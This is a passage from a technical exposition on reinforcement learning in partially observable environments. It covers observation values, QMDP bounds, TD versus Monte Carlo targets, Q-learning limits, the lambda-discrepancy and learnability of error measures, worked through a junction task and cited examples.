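Here Pr_π(s | y) is the long-run fraction of time steps with observation y when the environment is in state s. They need a long-run fraction because the same observation may occur at many times and in different states. They assume that every policy visits each state with a stable frequency that does not depend on the starting state. If the policy has memory, its return may depend on more than the environment state, so it is safer to average over histories, as in the formula that opens this section.

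The blank observation occurs only at step 2 of the junction task, so there is no question of which time step to count. Under the reference policy its value is

1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5

If the agent looks with probability p instead of 1/2, the value of the blank observation becomes p. The agent still makes the same turn after each history at the junction, and the three histories still have the values 1, 1 and 0. Only their frequencies change. The observation's value can therefore be anything from 0, if the agent never looks, to 1, if it always does. It is defined only for a given policy, including what the agent does before it receives the observation.

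The values of observations do not generally satisfy a Bellman equation either, because the blank observation no longer shows what the agent saw in the corridor. Under the reference policy, the corridor has a value of 1 with a sign and 0 without one, but a Bellman equation would require both values to be 0.5. This is a problem for learning methods that estimate one value from the next.

"The value of the blank observation" can also mean how well an agent can do if it sees only the blank. Such an agent turns left with some probability q. If the prize is on the left, it earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, and if the prize is on the right, it earns 1 − 2q. Each side is equally likely, so it earns 0 on average whatever q is.

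So 0.5 and 0 are both correct, but they measure different things. The 0.5 is a forecast, made from the blank observation alone, of the return for an agent that may remember a sign. Under the reference policy, three in four episodes end with +1 and one in four with −1, so a forecaster who sees only the blank minimizes squared error by predicting the mean, 0.5. The 0 is the highest expected return an agent can achieve when it can act only on the blank. A forecast of 0.5 does not imply that the current observation helps the agent choose, nor does a maximum of 0 imply that the forecast is wrong.

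### The order of the optimal values

The best achievable return can only rise as the agent gets more to act on:

J*(current observation) ≤ J*(history) ≤ J*(environment state)

The first inequality holds because every reactive policy is also a history-based policy that ignores everything but the latest observation. The second holds because an agent that sees the environment state as well as its history could ignore the state and follow the best history-based policy, so its best return is at least as high. By the Markov property, it can achieve the same best return using the environment state alone. If an agent state includes the current observation, the best return achievable with it lies between those achievable with the current observation alone and with the full history.

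A price of 0.2 on looking makes all three values in the junction task different.

| What the agent can act on | Best policy | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| current observation | wait, then turn either way | 0 |
| history | look, then follow the sign | 0.8 |
| environment state | wait, then turn towards the prize | 1 |

A reactive agent gains nothing by looking at the sign, because it has forgotten the sign by the time it has to turn. The agent that sees the environment state does not need the sign. Only the agent with a memory has a reason to look, and it should do so as long as the penalty for looking is below 1.

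An agent that always looks can earn 0.8 by remembering only whether the sign read "left", because it can infer that any other sign read "right". Under the reference policy, the same memory would not distinguish a sign that read "right" from no sign at all.

The inequalities compare only the best policies. An agent that looks, remembers the sign and always turns the wrong way earns −1.2, which is less than any sensible reactive agent earns.

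Singh and colleagues show that the gaps can be arbitrarily large, even when only two states look the same. In their example, one action in each state gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that gives R in one state gives −R in the other. With R = 1 and a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that sees the state can get a return of 10. A deterministic reactive agent always takes the same action, so it receives +1 at most once and −1 at every other step, for a return of at most −8. If it instead chooses between the two actions with equal probability at every step, its average return is 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, so it is wrong at most once, on the first step, and gets a return of at least 8. All of these gaps grow in proportion to R.

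Designers sometimes accept the lowest of these values. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) looks for policies that use only the current observation and the time, on the grounds that they scale well, are simple to implement and behave predictably. Another option is to move the memory into the environment. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites recent work which found that reactive policies can be optimal once the environment includes an external memory. If the agent in the junction task could write in a notebook and observe the open page at the junction, a reactive policy could also earn 0.8. The inequalities would still hold, but the memory would count as part of the environment instead of the agent.

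### QMDP and the worth of information

Optimal values for the environment state are much easier to compute than optimal values for beliefs, so it is tempting to use them as a substitute. A well-known way to do this is QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced. It begins by solving the task as if the agent could see everything. This gives V_MDP(s), the best return from each environment state, and the value of each first action:

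Q_MDP(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_MDP(s′)

It then averages these action values over the belief:

Q_QMDP(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) Q_MDP(s, a)

The agent takes the action with the highest average. This accounts for uncertainty in the current choice, because the agent must pick one action for all the states it considers possible. But V_MDP(s′) is the return of an agent that sees s′ and every later state, so the calculation assumes that all uncertainty disappears after one step.

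Under this assumption, an agent at the start of the junction task has no reason to look. It will soon see which side the prize is on, so it can wait and still collect a reward of 1.

| First action | True optimal value, looking free | QMDP, looking free | True optimal value, price 0.2 | QMDP, price 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| wait | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If looking carries no penalty, QMDP rates looking and waiting equally, so the agent has no basis for choosing to look. Any penalty makes it prefer to wait. It then walks through the corridor with an estimated value of 1 and reaches the junction, where QMDP correctly rates both turns at 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0. The estimate falls from 1 to 0 although nothing unexpected happened, because the calculation assumed information that the agent never received.

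Information has no reward of its own in a POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that the theory draws no distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gain information. Looking is valuable because it allows the agent to choose a better action later, and the Bellman equation for beliefs captures this by letting the later action depend on the observation. QMDP lets the later action depend on the hidden state itself, so the observation adds no value.

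Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, give an example in which the damage is even greater. The environment is in one of two equally likely states, and the agent earns 1 for guessing the right one and 0 for guessing wrong. It can also wait, in which case the state switches with probability 0.2 and the agent learns nothing. Its best option is to guess, for an expected reward of 0.5. QMDP values waiting at γ, which is at least 0.9 in the example, because it assumes the agent will know the state afterwards. Waiting leaves the agent's belief unchanged, so an agent that followed these estimates would wait forever and earn nothing.

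The fast informed bound, a tighter estimate, assumes that the agent learns each state one step late. In the guessing example, the state it learns is still the current one with probability 0.8, so the estimated value of waiting falls to 0.8γ, which is still too high. Krale and colleagues add another step of delay, which reduces the best estimate to 0.68γ². These delays do not improve the estimate in the junction task, because the prize does not move. Information about its position stays accurate, and even with a two-step delay the agent receives it before having to turn.

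All these estimates err upwards because they give an imaginary agent extra information, which it is free to ignore. The optimal values are in order for the same reason. The estimates are therefore useful as upper bounds. If a policy's actual return is close to the bound, no other policy can be much better. Krale and colleagues found that an established POMDP solver closed the gap faster when it started from their tighter bounds. A cruder method averages V_MDP(s) over the belief without first choosing an action. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that this bound is never tighter than QMDP. At the junction, it gives a value of 1 even to an agent that waited.

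Sutton and Barto say that QMDP, when used to choose actions, cannot produce policies that act to gain information, but that it can work surprisingly well in many cases. These are presumably tasks in which the agent learns what it needs to know while doing what it would have done anyway.

### No policy is best for every observation

In an MDP, one policy can achieve the highest possible value in every state at once, and such a policy is normally called "optimal". Singh and colleagues prove that there may be no such policy when values are assigned to observations instead of states. In their example, which has four states, three observations and a single decision, any change to the policy that raises the value of one observation lowers the value of another.

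The junction task behaves the same way if the penalty for looking is larger than the benefit, say 1.5. An agent that looks with probability p and follows any sign it sees has a value of p × (1 − 1.5) = −0.5p at the start. The blank observation has a value of p, because the agent has already received the penalty by then. The start therefore has its highest value under a policy that never looks, and the blank observation has its highest value under one that always looks.

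The conflict comes from what Singh and colleagues call a dual effect. Changing the policy changes both the returns that follow each state and how often each state lies behind an observation. When the agent looks more often, it reaches the junction with higher-value histories more often, but the value of each history does not increase. The conflict disappears if we compare values across histories instead of observations, because a policy that never looks but would follow a sign if it saw one is the best available after every history.

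Values of environment states are no better as a standard for reactive agents. Turning left at the blank junction is best if the prize is on the left and worst if it is on the right, but the agent must use the same rule in both cases.

To rank reactive policies, one therefore has to combine the values of the observations into one number, which requires weights. One could weight each observation by the probability of starting there, but Singh and colleagues object that this gives undue attention to the beginning of a task that never ends. They prefer to weight each observation by how often it occurs in the long run. Let W be the weighted sum and ρ the average reward per step. The long-run frequencies are the same one step later, so

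W = ρ + γW, and therefore W = ρ / (1 − γ)

The policy with the highest W is thus the one with the highest average reward, whatever the discount rate, and Singh and colleagues recommend average reward as the criterion for tasks with hidden states. They admit that their definition of an optimal policy is somewhat arbitrary, because the only reason to restrict the search to fixed reactive policies is to limit computation. In the junction task, where every episode ends, the value at the start is already the expected return of the whole episode. If looking reduces the return by 1.5, the right policy is never to look, even though the blank observation then has a value of 0.

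## What value learning converges to when the input hides something

An agent that does not know the environment's probabilities has to estimate values from experience. Two basic methods differ in the target they move each estimate towards. Monte Carlo learning waits for the end of the episode and uses the return that actually followed. Temporal-difference learning, or TD, updates after every step and uses the reward plus the current estimate for the next input. For a table with one value per observation, the TD update is

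V(y) ← V(y) + α [R + γV(y′) − V(y)]

where y and y′ are successive observations, R is the reward between them and α is a small step size. Training one estimate on another in this way is called bootstrapping. If the input is the environment state, both methods settle on the same values, because those values satisfy a Bellman equation. The values of observations generally do not, so the two methods can settle on different numbers.

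Q-learning bootstraps too, but it estimates a value for each action:

Q(z, a) ← Q(z, a) + α [R + γ max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) − Q(z, a)]

Because of the maximum, the target is the value of acting greedily from the next step on. The policy that collects the data, called the behaviour policy, may be different.

### One-step targets and full returns

Suppose an agent follows the reference policy in the junction task, and someone uses its episodes to learn one value per observation.

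| Observation | One-step TD | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| sign reads "left" | 0.5 | 1 |
| sign reads "right" | 0.5 | 1 |
| corridor, no sign | 0.5 | 0 |
| blank junction | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both methods give the blank junction its correct value of 0.5. TD learning goes wrong one step earlier. Every corridor observation leads to a reward of 0 and then the blank, so its TD target is always 0.5, whether or not the observation shows a sign. Monte Carlo learning instead averages the returns that followed each corridor observation, which are 1, 1 and 0, without using the value estimate for the blank.

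The difference affects the agent's first choice. Looking leads to one of the two signs and waiting leads to no sign, so one-step learning values both actions at 0.5, however much data it has, and the agent has no reason to look. With full returns, looking is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.

A parameter λ between 0 and 1 blends the two methods. Let G⁽ⁿ⁾ be the target that uses n real rewards before it falls back on an estimate. The λ-return is

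G^λ = (1 − λ) [G⁽¹⁾ + λG⁽²⁾ + λ²G⁽³⁾ + …]

The λ-return is the one-step target when λ = 0 and the full return when λ = 1. In the junction task, each sign gets the value 0.5 + 0.5λ and the empty corridor gets 0.5 − 0.5λ, so the estimated advantage of looking over waiting is λ.

One-step estimates can fall outside the range of the correct values of the observations concerned. In the workshop slides *Partial Observability and Asymmetric Observability*, Lambrechts (2025) gives the values for the Aliased Tiger, a small problem in which the agent state is the latest observation. The observation "Left" has the value γ/(1 − γ) and "Right" has γ²/(1 − γ), but the Bellman equations over observations give both of them γ/(2(1 − γ)). At a discount rate of 0.9, the correct values are 9 and 8.1, and the bootstrapped value is 4.5 for both. The same happens in the junction task, where both signs are worth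 1 but get 0.5 because episodes without a sign pass through the same blank junction. Lambrechts adds that a careful definition of such values would also include the time step.

### Data from a better-informed policy

Q-learning on the same episodes goes wrong in another way. At the junction, the reference policy turns right only after a sign that read "right", so every recorded right turn earns 1. It turns left after a sign that read "left", which happens in a quarter of all episodes and earns 1, and after waiting, which happens in half of them and earns 0 on average. The table's entries for the blank junction therefore converge to

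Q(blank, right) = 1

Q(blank, left) = (1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) / (3/4) = 1/3

The greedy choice is always to turn right. An agent that does so finds the prize half the time and earns 0 on average, but its estimated return is 1. The maximum of 1 spreads backwards through the table, so every corridor observation and both actions at the start also get the value 1.

This happens because the data came from a policy that used information missing from the table's input. The reference policy turned right because the sign showed that the prize was there. The table omits the sign, so it attributes the whole result to the turn. Statisticians call this confounding. Similarly, if doctors gave a drug only to patients whose test predicted that it would work, and the records omitted the test, the drug would appear to work for everyone.

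There are two ways to fix this. One is to collect data with a policy that receives only the table's input. If the agent tosses a coin at the junction, both turns get the value 0, which is the best a reactive agent can achieve. The other is to add the remembered sign to the table's input. This also requires some exploration, because the reference policy never turns against a sign, so its data contain no examples of doing so.

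### The averaged decision process

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, describe the general limit of Q-learning on agent states. They consider a table over finitely many agent states z and actions a, and a fixed behaviour policy μ that chooses actions based only on z. The environment state, observation, agent state and action together then form a Markov chain. This chain must settle into stable long-run frequencies in which every pair of z and a keeps occurring. The step sizes must shrink, with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.

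Let ζ(s | z) be the long-run probability of environment state s when the agent state is z. Under these conditions Q-learning converges, with probability 1, to the solution of

Q(z, a) = r_μ(z, a) + γ Σ_z′ P_μ(z′ | z, a) max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)

where r_μ(z, a) = Σ_s ζ(s | z) r(s, a), and P_μ averages the probabilities of the next agent state with the same weights. This is the Bellman equation of an ordinary MDP whose states are the agent states. Q-learning solves that averaged process correctly, but nobody acts in it. Its rewards and transitions depend on μ, because μ determines how often each environment state lies behind each agent state. In a fully observed MDP, by contrast, the limit is the same for every behaviour policy that keeps trying all the actions.

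The junction data violate one of the conditions because the reference policy chooses its turn from a remembered sign that the table leaves out. The prize is on the right with probability 1/2 given only the blank observation, but with certainty given the blank and a recorded right turn. The weights therefore depend on the action as well as on z, and the table's values for the two turns come from different sets of episodes.

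The learned policy may be poor even when all the conditions hold. Sinha and colleagues tested a task with six environment states, two observations and two actions, in which the agent state is the latest observation. The best fixed deterministic policy has a return of 2.633. They ran Q-learning with three behaviour policies, all of which tried both actions after each observation, but with different probabilities. Q-learning found the best policy when the behaviour policy took action 0 with probability 0.8 after one observation and 0.2 after the other. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the learned greedy policy's return was 1.064, and with 0.2 and 0.8 it was 0. The bound on the loss of an approximate information state also applies to the learned policy, with the averaged process as the model.

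**Periodic Q-learning.** The earlier row-of-cells example showed that an agent with a poor memory may do better if its policy changes with time. Sinha and colleagues therefore keep L tables and use them in rotation, with each table bootstrapping from the next. The tables converge to the solution of an averaged process that repeats every L steps. In the row of cells, the best policy of period 1 returns 4.022, the best of period 3 returns 7.479 and the best of period 9 returns 9.607, against a maximum of 10. A longer period can lower the best return, because a policy of period 3 is not generally a policy of period 4. The best policy of period 4 returns only 6.184.

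In the six-state task, rotating between two tables raises the best achievable return from 2.633 to 6.793. Q-learning reached 6.793 with one behaviour policy, but only 1.064 and 0.532 with two others. Rotating tables therefore allows more policies, but the result still depends on the behaviour policy that collects the data. Rotation would not help in the junction task, because the blank observation already occurs only at step 2.

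**Regularised Q-learning.** Many practical algorithms reward the policy for staying random, which encourages exploration. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* covers this case. With an entropy bonus, a smooth function replaces the maximum in the target,

(1/β) ln Σ_a′ exp(β Q(z′, a′))

and the learned policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(z, a)). The values converge under the same kind of conditions, to the solution of a regularised averaged process that still depends on the behaviour policy. The learned policy is random, as the best fixed policy for a forgetful agent may be, but the theorem does not guarantee that it has the right probabilities. With β = 1 and the values 1 and 1/3 from the junction data, the agent turns right about 66 percent of the time, and it still earns 0.

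These results exclude many methods used in practice. The proofs require a fixed behaviour policy, whereas most agents collect data with a policy that changes as their estimates change. The proofs also assume that values are stored in a table and that the rule for updating the agent state is fixed. Sinha and colleagues list changing behaviour policies and function approximation as future work.

### A test for hidden information

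The disagreement between one-step and full-return estimates can also be useful, because the agent can measure it without knowing anything about the environment state. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, define the λ-discrepancy as the size of the difference between action values learned with two settings of λ. One version is the root mean square over the observations and actions that the agent meets:

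Λ = √( E[ (Q^λ₁(y, a) − Q^λ₂(y, a))² ] )

The theory concerns policies that act on the current observation. For example, an agent in the junction task might look half the time, forget the sign and turn left with probability q. Full returns give the sign "left" a value of 2q − 1 and the sign "right" a value of 1 − 2q. One-step learning gives both the value of the blank, which is 0. With λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1, the discrepancy is |2q − 1| / √6, or about 0.41 if the agent always turns the same way. It disappears only at q = 1/2, when the agent is equally likely to turn either way and the prize's location doesn't affect its expected return.

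Allen and colleagues prove more generally that if any policy produces a discrepancy in a given environment, almost all policies do, so a policy drawn at random has probability 0 of producing none. This is because the discrepancy is the size of an analytic function of the policy's probabilities, and such a function is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere. For example, 2q − 1 is zero only at q = 1/2. Allen and colleagues also prove that the discrepancy is zero for every policy if each observation can come from only one environment state.

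A discrepancy therefore proves that the input hides something relevant, provided that the estimates have converged. If there is no discrepancy, the input may still hide something. This is harmless if the hidden states behind an observation always occur in the same proportions whatever came before, because the agent then loses nothing by treating the hidden part as a random event that happens later. But the test can also miss hidden information that matters. In an environment called Parity Check, the agent sees two colours, one after the other, and then has to go up if they match and down if they do not. Neither colour predicts anything by itself, so every observation has an expected return of 0 under every reactive policy and the discrepancy is always 0, although an agent that remembered both colours could always choose correctly. Allen and colleagues found that almost any randomly chosen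 one-bit memory broke the symmetry and revealed a discrepancy. They argue that such environments are rare.

The measure can also guide what an agent should remember. In several small POMDPs, Allen and colleagues generated random policies, chose the one with the largest discrepancy and adjusted a memory to reduce that discrepancy. Policies they then trained with this memory earned more reward. For larger problems, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm, with a recurrent network. They gave it two critics with different values of λ and added the squared difference between them to the training objective.

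Over 30 runs per task, the agent with the extra objective learned faster and ended with significantly higher returns than an ordinary recurrent agent and a memoryless one on all four tasks: the game Battleship, a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, in which a robot has to find valuable rocks with unreliable sensors. In the larger RockSample task, the other agents learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved. On the small classic problems, both recurrent agents were close to optimal, which left little to gain.

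The hyperparameter search offers some evidence that the objective itself caused the improvement. It included agents with two critics but no penalty on their difference, and none of these performed best. The search also tended to select values of λ near 0 and 1, where the theory predicts the largest discrepancy. However, the proofs concern converged values, while training penalises differences between two critics that are still learning, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement.

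### Committing to an action

If the averaged process depends on how the agent collects its data, one can try to collect data that make the average useful. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026), in *Commit to the Bit*, do this for agents that act on the current observation alone. Their algorithm, Committed Q-learning, changes one line of ordinary Q-learning. The agent chooses an action when a new observation appears and keeps repeating it until the observation changes. (The "action" may also be a fixed lottery over actions.)

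The paper's main example is a corridor of k cells that all look the same. The agent starts just outside and can either leave to the left, which ends the episode with a reward of −1, or enter the corridor. Each step into a corridor cell gives −1, and leaving at the far end gives k. Always going right therefore returns 0, the best possible return.

Take ten cells and a behaviour policy that tosses a coin in the corridor at every step. The agent wanders near the entrance and rarely reaches the far end, so only 1 in 55 of its right moves starts from the last cell. In the averaged process, the value v of always going right satisfies

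v = 54/55 × (−1 + v) + 1/55 × 10

which gives v = −44. Entering the corridor then looks far worse than leaving at once. If the agent instead commits to going right, it passes through each cell once, so 1 in 10 of its right moves leaves the corridor:

v = 9/10 × (−1 + v) + 1/10 × 10

This gives v = 1, the true value of the first cell. Including the step that enters the corridor, the total is 0, which the agent correctly prefers to −1. In simulations with 1,000 random seeds, ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors, while the committed version soon found the best policy.

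For greedy choices to work here, the agent needs the value of the cell where it enters the corridor. The average over all ten cells, 5.5, would be a more accurate forecast for an agent somewhere in the corridor, but it would exaggerate the benefit of entering. If leaving to the left gave +1 instead of −1, an agent that used 5.5 would wrongly enter.

Eberhard and colleagues prove that Committed Q-learning converges if every policy eventually ends the episode, the behaviour policy tries every option and the step sizes shrink suitably. To prove that it converges to the best reactive policy, they also assume that the environment is rewire-robust. A rewiring changes only the mix of hidden states in which the agent enters an observation, and the new mix must combine ways in which the agent could already enter it. The environment is rewire-robust if a policy that is optimal after any rewiring is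 also optimal in the original environment.

The corridor meets this condition, because going right is best wherever the agent enters. The paper also gives an environment that fails it, where the right choice in one position requires the shared observation to have a value above 0 and the right choice in another requires a value below 0. Earlier proofs made the stricter assumption that all states behind an observation have identical optimal action values, which rules out the corridor. Some assumption is probably unavoidable, since finding the best reactive policy is NP-complete in general, so no efficient method is known. Nobody has yet shown how much the agent loses when rewire-robustness holds only approximately.

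Commitment has no effect in the junction task, where every observation lasts a single step. It also can't give a reactive agent a memory. Eberhard and colleagues discuss a similar maze in which the first observation shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor. Their guarantee applies to this maze only if the agent's input includes that first observation.

### Two kinds of loss in a solvable case

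An agent with a limited input can perform poorly because no good policy is available to it, or because learning fails to find one that is available. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) calculates the loss from each cause exactly for a small control problem. The agent observes a quantity v every 0.05 time units and pushes it towards zero with a force u. A hidden quantity also pushes on v, and its influence fades over about one time unit. The running cost is v² + u². The agent's policy is u = −kv, where k, called the gain, is the only number it learns.

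The ideal controller estimates the hidden push from all past observations and has a cost of 0.1989. The best policy of the form u = −kv has a gain of 1.649 and a cost of 0.2196, which is only 10.4 percent more. Gözel considers an actor-critic agent whose critic uses one-step TD to estimate future cost as a quadratic function of v. A quadratic can represent the true values, so any error comes from what the input leaves out. The average update to the gain is zero only at a gain of 24.79, where the cost is 0.2964, or 35 percent above that of the best policy the agent could have learned.

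The critic goes wrong by extrapolating from a single step. When v is large, the hidden push that made it large is usually still there, so v hardly falls over the next 0.05 time units. Let c be the cost per step for each unit of v², β the discount per step and ρ the correlation between successive values of v. The critic's coefficient on v² is

c (1 + βρ² + β²ρ⁴ + …) = c / (1 − βρ²)

This sum extends the slow decline over one step at the same rate forever, but the hidden push fades and v falls faster. At the best gain, the sum is about 90 and the coefficient is 16.7, compared with the true value of 1.11 given by Gözel. A critic that exaggerates the future cost of a large v this much leads the actor to push harder and harder.

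A longer look-ahead corrects this, because the targets then include what happens after the first step. The excess cost stays near a third up to λ = 0.95, has halved by about 0.985 and is 1.5 percent at 0.99. The look-ahead needed depends on how long the hidden influence lasts. At λ = 0.95 the agent uses real costs over about one time unit before it falls back on its estimate, and at 0.99 over about four. If the hidden influence fades twice as fast, a smaller λ is enough. At λ = 0.97, the faster fading reduces the excess from 29.6 to 3.9 percent.

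Gözel also trained neural networks with PPO on this problem, for ten million steps with five random seeds per setting. Some networks received only the current observation, and others received the last 32, enough to provide information about the hidden push.

| Cost | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| prediction for an agent without memory | 0.2921 | 0.2229 |
| networks with the current observation (median) | 0.3175 | 0.2338 |
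| networks with the last 32 observations (median) | 0.3165 | 0.2265 |

The longer input made little difference at either setting, and no run did better than the best memoryless policy. Gözel had suspected that the agents failed at λ = 0.9 because their exploration faded during training, and preregistered a test of this. With exploration held constant, all five agents at λ = 0.9 still moved away from the good solution, while four of five at λ = 0.99 stayed close to it.

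The result on memory is the least certain. Gözel's earlier implementation did reach the best memoryless cost at λ = 0.9 when given the last 32 observations, but its training run was shorter. The paper includes no tests of recurrent networks. Allen and colleagues' recurrent agents did benefit from memory, particularly with an objective that made them use it. Both sets of experiments suggest that giving a network past observations is different from training it to extract useful information from them.

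The exact calculations describe the average update, not what a noisy learner does in a limited time. Six simulated learners that started at the best gain all moved away from it, but after 1.2 million steps they had reached only about 4.8, far short of 24.79. The calculations also leave out a disadvantage of longer look-ahead, which is that targets with more real rewards vary more by chance and usually need more data.

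The ratio between the two losses also doesn't carry over to other tasks. Gözel's problem has a good memoryless policy, but the junction task has none. The best reactive policy there earns 0, while an agent with memory earns 1. A reactive agent's entire loss therefore comes from the policies available to it, and no choice of λ can reduce it. If an agent can remember the sign but its critic sees only the observation, the learning problem returns, because with one-step targets the critic gives looking and waiting the same value.

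## When features may be treated as observations, and when not

The convergence results above mostly concern an agent whose observations omit part of the environment state. They apply equally to an agent that receives the full state but represents it too coarsely, as long as the representation stays fixed.

### Fixed features as coarse observations

Let x(s) be a fixed feature function. One agent sees the state s but learns and acts using only x(s). Another has a sensor that outputs only x(s). If they share a learning rule and a policy, the sequence of features, actions and rewards has the same probabilities for both, so they learn the same values, with the same errors. Eberhard and colleagues use this equivalence explicitly. In "hard state aggregation", each state belongs to exactly one group and the learner sees only the group. They treat this and deterministic observations as one problem,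 so their proof for Committed Q-learning covers both. In the random walk over 1,000 positions, the agent learns the same ten values whether a designer grouped the positions into hundreds or the agent's sensor reports only which hundred it is in.

Sutton and Barto call it "somewhat surprising and not widely recognized" that the theory of approximate value functions already includes much of partial observability. If the formula for a value estimate ignores a variable, the estimate is the same whether or not the agent can observe it, so every result they prove for such formulas also holds when the variable is unobserved. The results also cover noisy sensors if we count the latest reading as part of the environment state. For an agent with a memory, the history takes the place of the state s.

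A method that learns linear value estimates from fixed features may find the wrong weights even when some choice of weights gives the true values exactly. *Conditions on Features for Temporal Difference-Like Methods to Converge* (Hutter, Yang-Zhao and Majeed, 2019) proves a sufficient condition for a broad class of these methods, including TD, to avoid this error. The condition is that every weighted sum of the features, except the one that is zero everywhere, reaches its highest and lowest values on sets of states that the agent visits with positive frequency. Grouped states meet this condition because any weighted sum is constant within each group, but most other features do not.

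The equivalence assumes that only the features are available. In practice, a designer can often change the encoder, the part of the network that turns inputs into features, or use the raw observations.

### Lost by the sensor or lost by the encoder

Two agents in the junction task keep only the latest observation and always turn left. One always looks at the sign and the other always waits. At the junction they have identical features, and both earn 0 on average. An encoder that kept the sign could let the agent that looked choose the correct turn and earn 1. No encoder can help the agent that waited, because features cannot add information that the history lacks. That agent would have to look at the sign or get a better sensor.

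To tell the two cases apart, one can train a second value estimate on the full history and compare how well the two estimates predict the returns of held-out episodes. If the features z are a function of the history h, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

E[(G − v(z))²] = E[(G − v(h))²] + E[(v(h) − v(z))²]

The cross term vanishes because v(h) is the average return after h, so the remaining error G − v(h) averages to zero after every history. The last term is the encoder loss, the part of the error that better features could remove. No feature of the same history can reduce the term before it, which comes from what the sensors missed and from later chance events. Separating these two sources takes an estimate that also uses the environment state, which usually requires a simulator.

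| Agent at the junction | Error from features | Error from history | Encoder loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| always looks, forgets, turns left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| always waits, turns left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| reference policy, estimate from the blank only | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Under the reference policy, the agent remembers the sign, but the value estimate does not depend on it. The estimate of 0.5 is therefore wrong by 0.5 after every history, so the encoder loss is 0.25.

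For this comparison, the estimate from features should be learned from full returns, because one-step targets may distort it for the reasons given in the previous section. Comparing action values is also better than comparing state values. Suppose an agent looks at the sign, forgets it and then turns left or right at random. Its expected return is 0 after either sign, so the two state-value estimates agree even though the encoder has discarded everything useful. The action values differ, because after a sign that read "left", a left turn is worth 1 and a right turn −1, while given only the blank both are worth 0. The same comparison would reveal the hidden information in Parity Check, which the λ-discrepancy misses.

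If the network given the history has a lower error on held-out episodes, that is good evidence that the encoder has lost information. Equal errors are weaker evidence that it hasn't, since the second network may have failed to use its longer input, as Gözel's networks largely did with their 32 observations. The result also applies only to the situations in the data. The encoder of the agent that always waits may be unable to retain information from a sign, but the test can't detect this until the agent looks at one.

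### What the recorded data determine

Some quantities cannot be calculated from a log of features, actions and rewards alone, however long the log is. Sutton and Barto call a quantity learnable if unlimited experience would determine it. They use Markov reward processes, which are MDPs without actions, to show that two familiar measures of error are not learnable.

Their simplest example compares two processes. The first has one state and gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The second has two states, one that always gives 0 and one that always gives 2, and at each step the process stays in its current state or switches with equal probability. All the states have the same single feature, so the estimated value is one weight w everywhere. If the second process starts in either state with equal probability, both processes produce streams of 0s and 2s with the same probabilities,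 so we can't tell them apart from any amount of data.

The value error is the average squared distance from the true values, with μ(s) as the fraction of time spent in s:

VE(w) = Σ_s μ(s) [v(s) − v̂(s, w)]²

With a discount rate of 0, the true value is 1 in the first process, and the two true values are 0 and 2 in the second. At w = 1 the value error is therefore 0 in the first process and 1 in the second, so it is not learnable. The best weight, however, is 1 in both. The reason is that the return error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the return that actually followed, is learnable, and it differs from the value error only by a term without w:

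E[(G − v̂(S, w))²] = VE(w) + E[(G − v(S))²]

This is the same split as before, with the environment state in place of the history. In both processes the return error is (w − 1)² + 1. The 1 comes from chance in the first process and from the hidden state in the second. In both cases, the weights that minimise the return error also minimise the value error, so a learner can find them without knowing the size of the value error.

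**The Bellman error.** This measure asks how far the estimates are from satisfying the Bellman equation:

BE(w) = Σ_s μ(s) (E[R + γv̂(S′, w) | S = s] − v̂(s, w))²

Here even the best weights may not be learnable. Sutton and Barto's example again has two processes:

- **Two states.** A leads to B with a reward of 0. From B, the process either stays with a reward of −1 or returns to A with a reward of 1, each with probability 1/2.
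- **Three states.** A leads to B or B′ with equal probability and a reward of 0. B always returns to A with a reward of 1. B′ gives −1 and leads to B or B′ with equal probability. B and B′ have the same features, so they share a weight.

Both processes produce logs in which an A is followed by 0, then by a run of Bs that each give −1 except the last, which gives 1. A run of k Bs has probability 2⁻ᵏ in either process. With both weights at zero, the value estimates satisfy the Bellman equation in the two-state process, so the Bellman error is 0. In the three-state process, the expected target is 1 in B and −1 in B′. The process spends a third of its time in each state, so the Bellman error is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3.

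Zero weights minimise the Bellman error in the two-state process at any discount rate, but not in the three-state one. In the three-state process, B always leads to A with a reward of 1, so lowering A's value reduces the error at B but increases it at A. As the discount rate approaches 1, the weights that minimise the overall error make A's value 1/2 lower than B's. Sutton and Barto give these weights as −1/2 for A and 0 for B. Solving the equations for γ below 1 and then taking the limit seems to give −1/3 and 1/6 instead, with the same difference of 1/2. The best weights therefore depend on which process produced the log, and the two processes can't be told apart from the log. Zero weights minimise the value error in both processes. In the three-state process, A's true value is 0, and those of B and B′ are 1 and −1, which average to 0.

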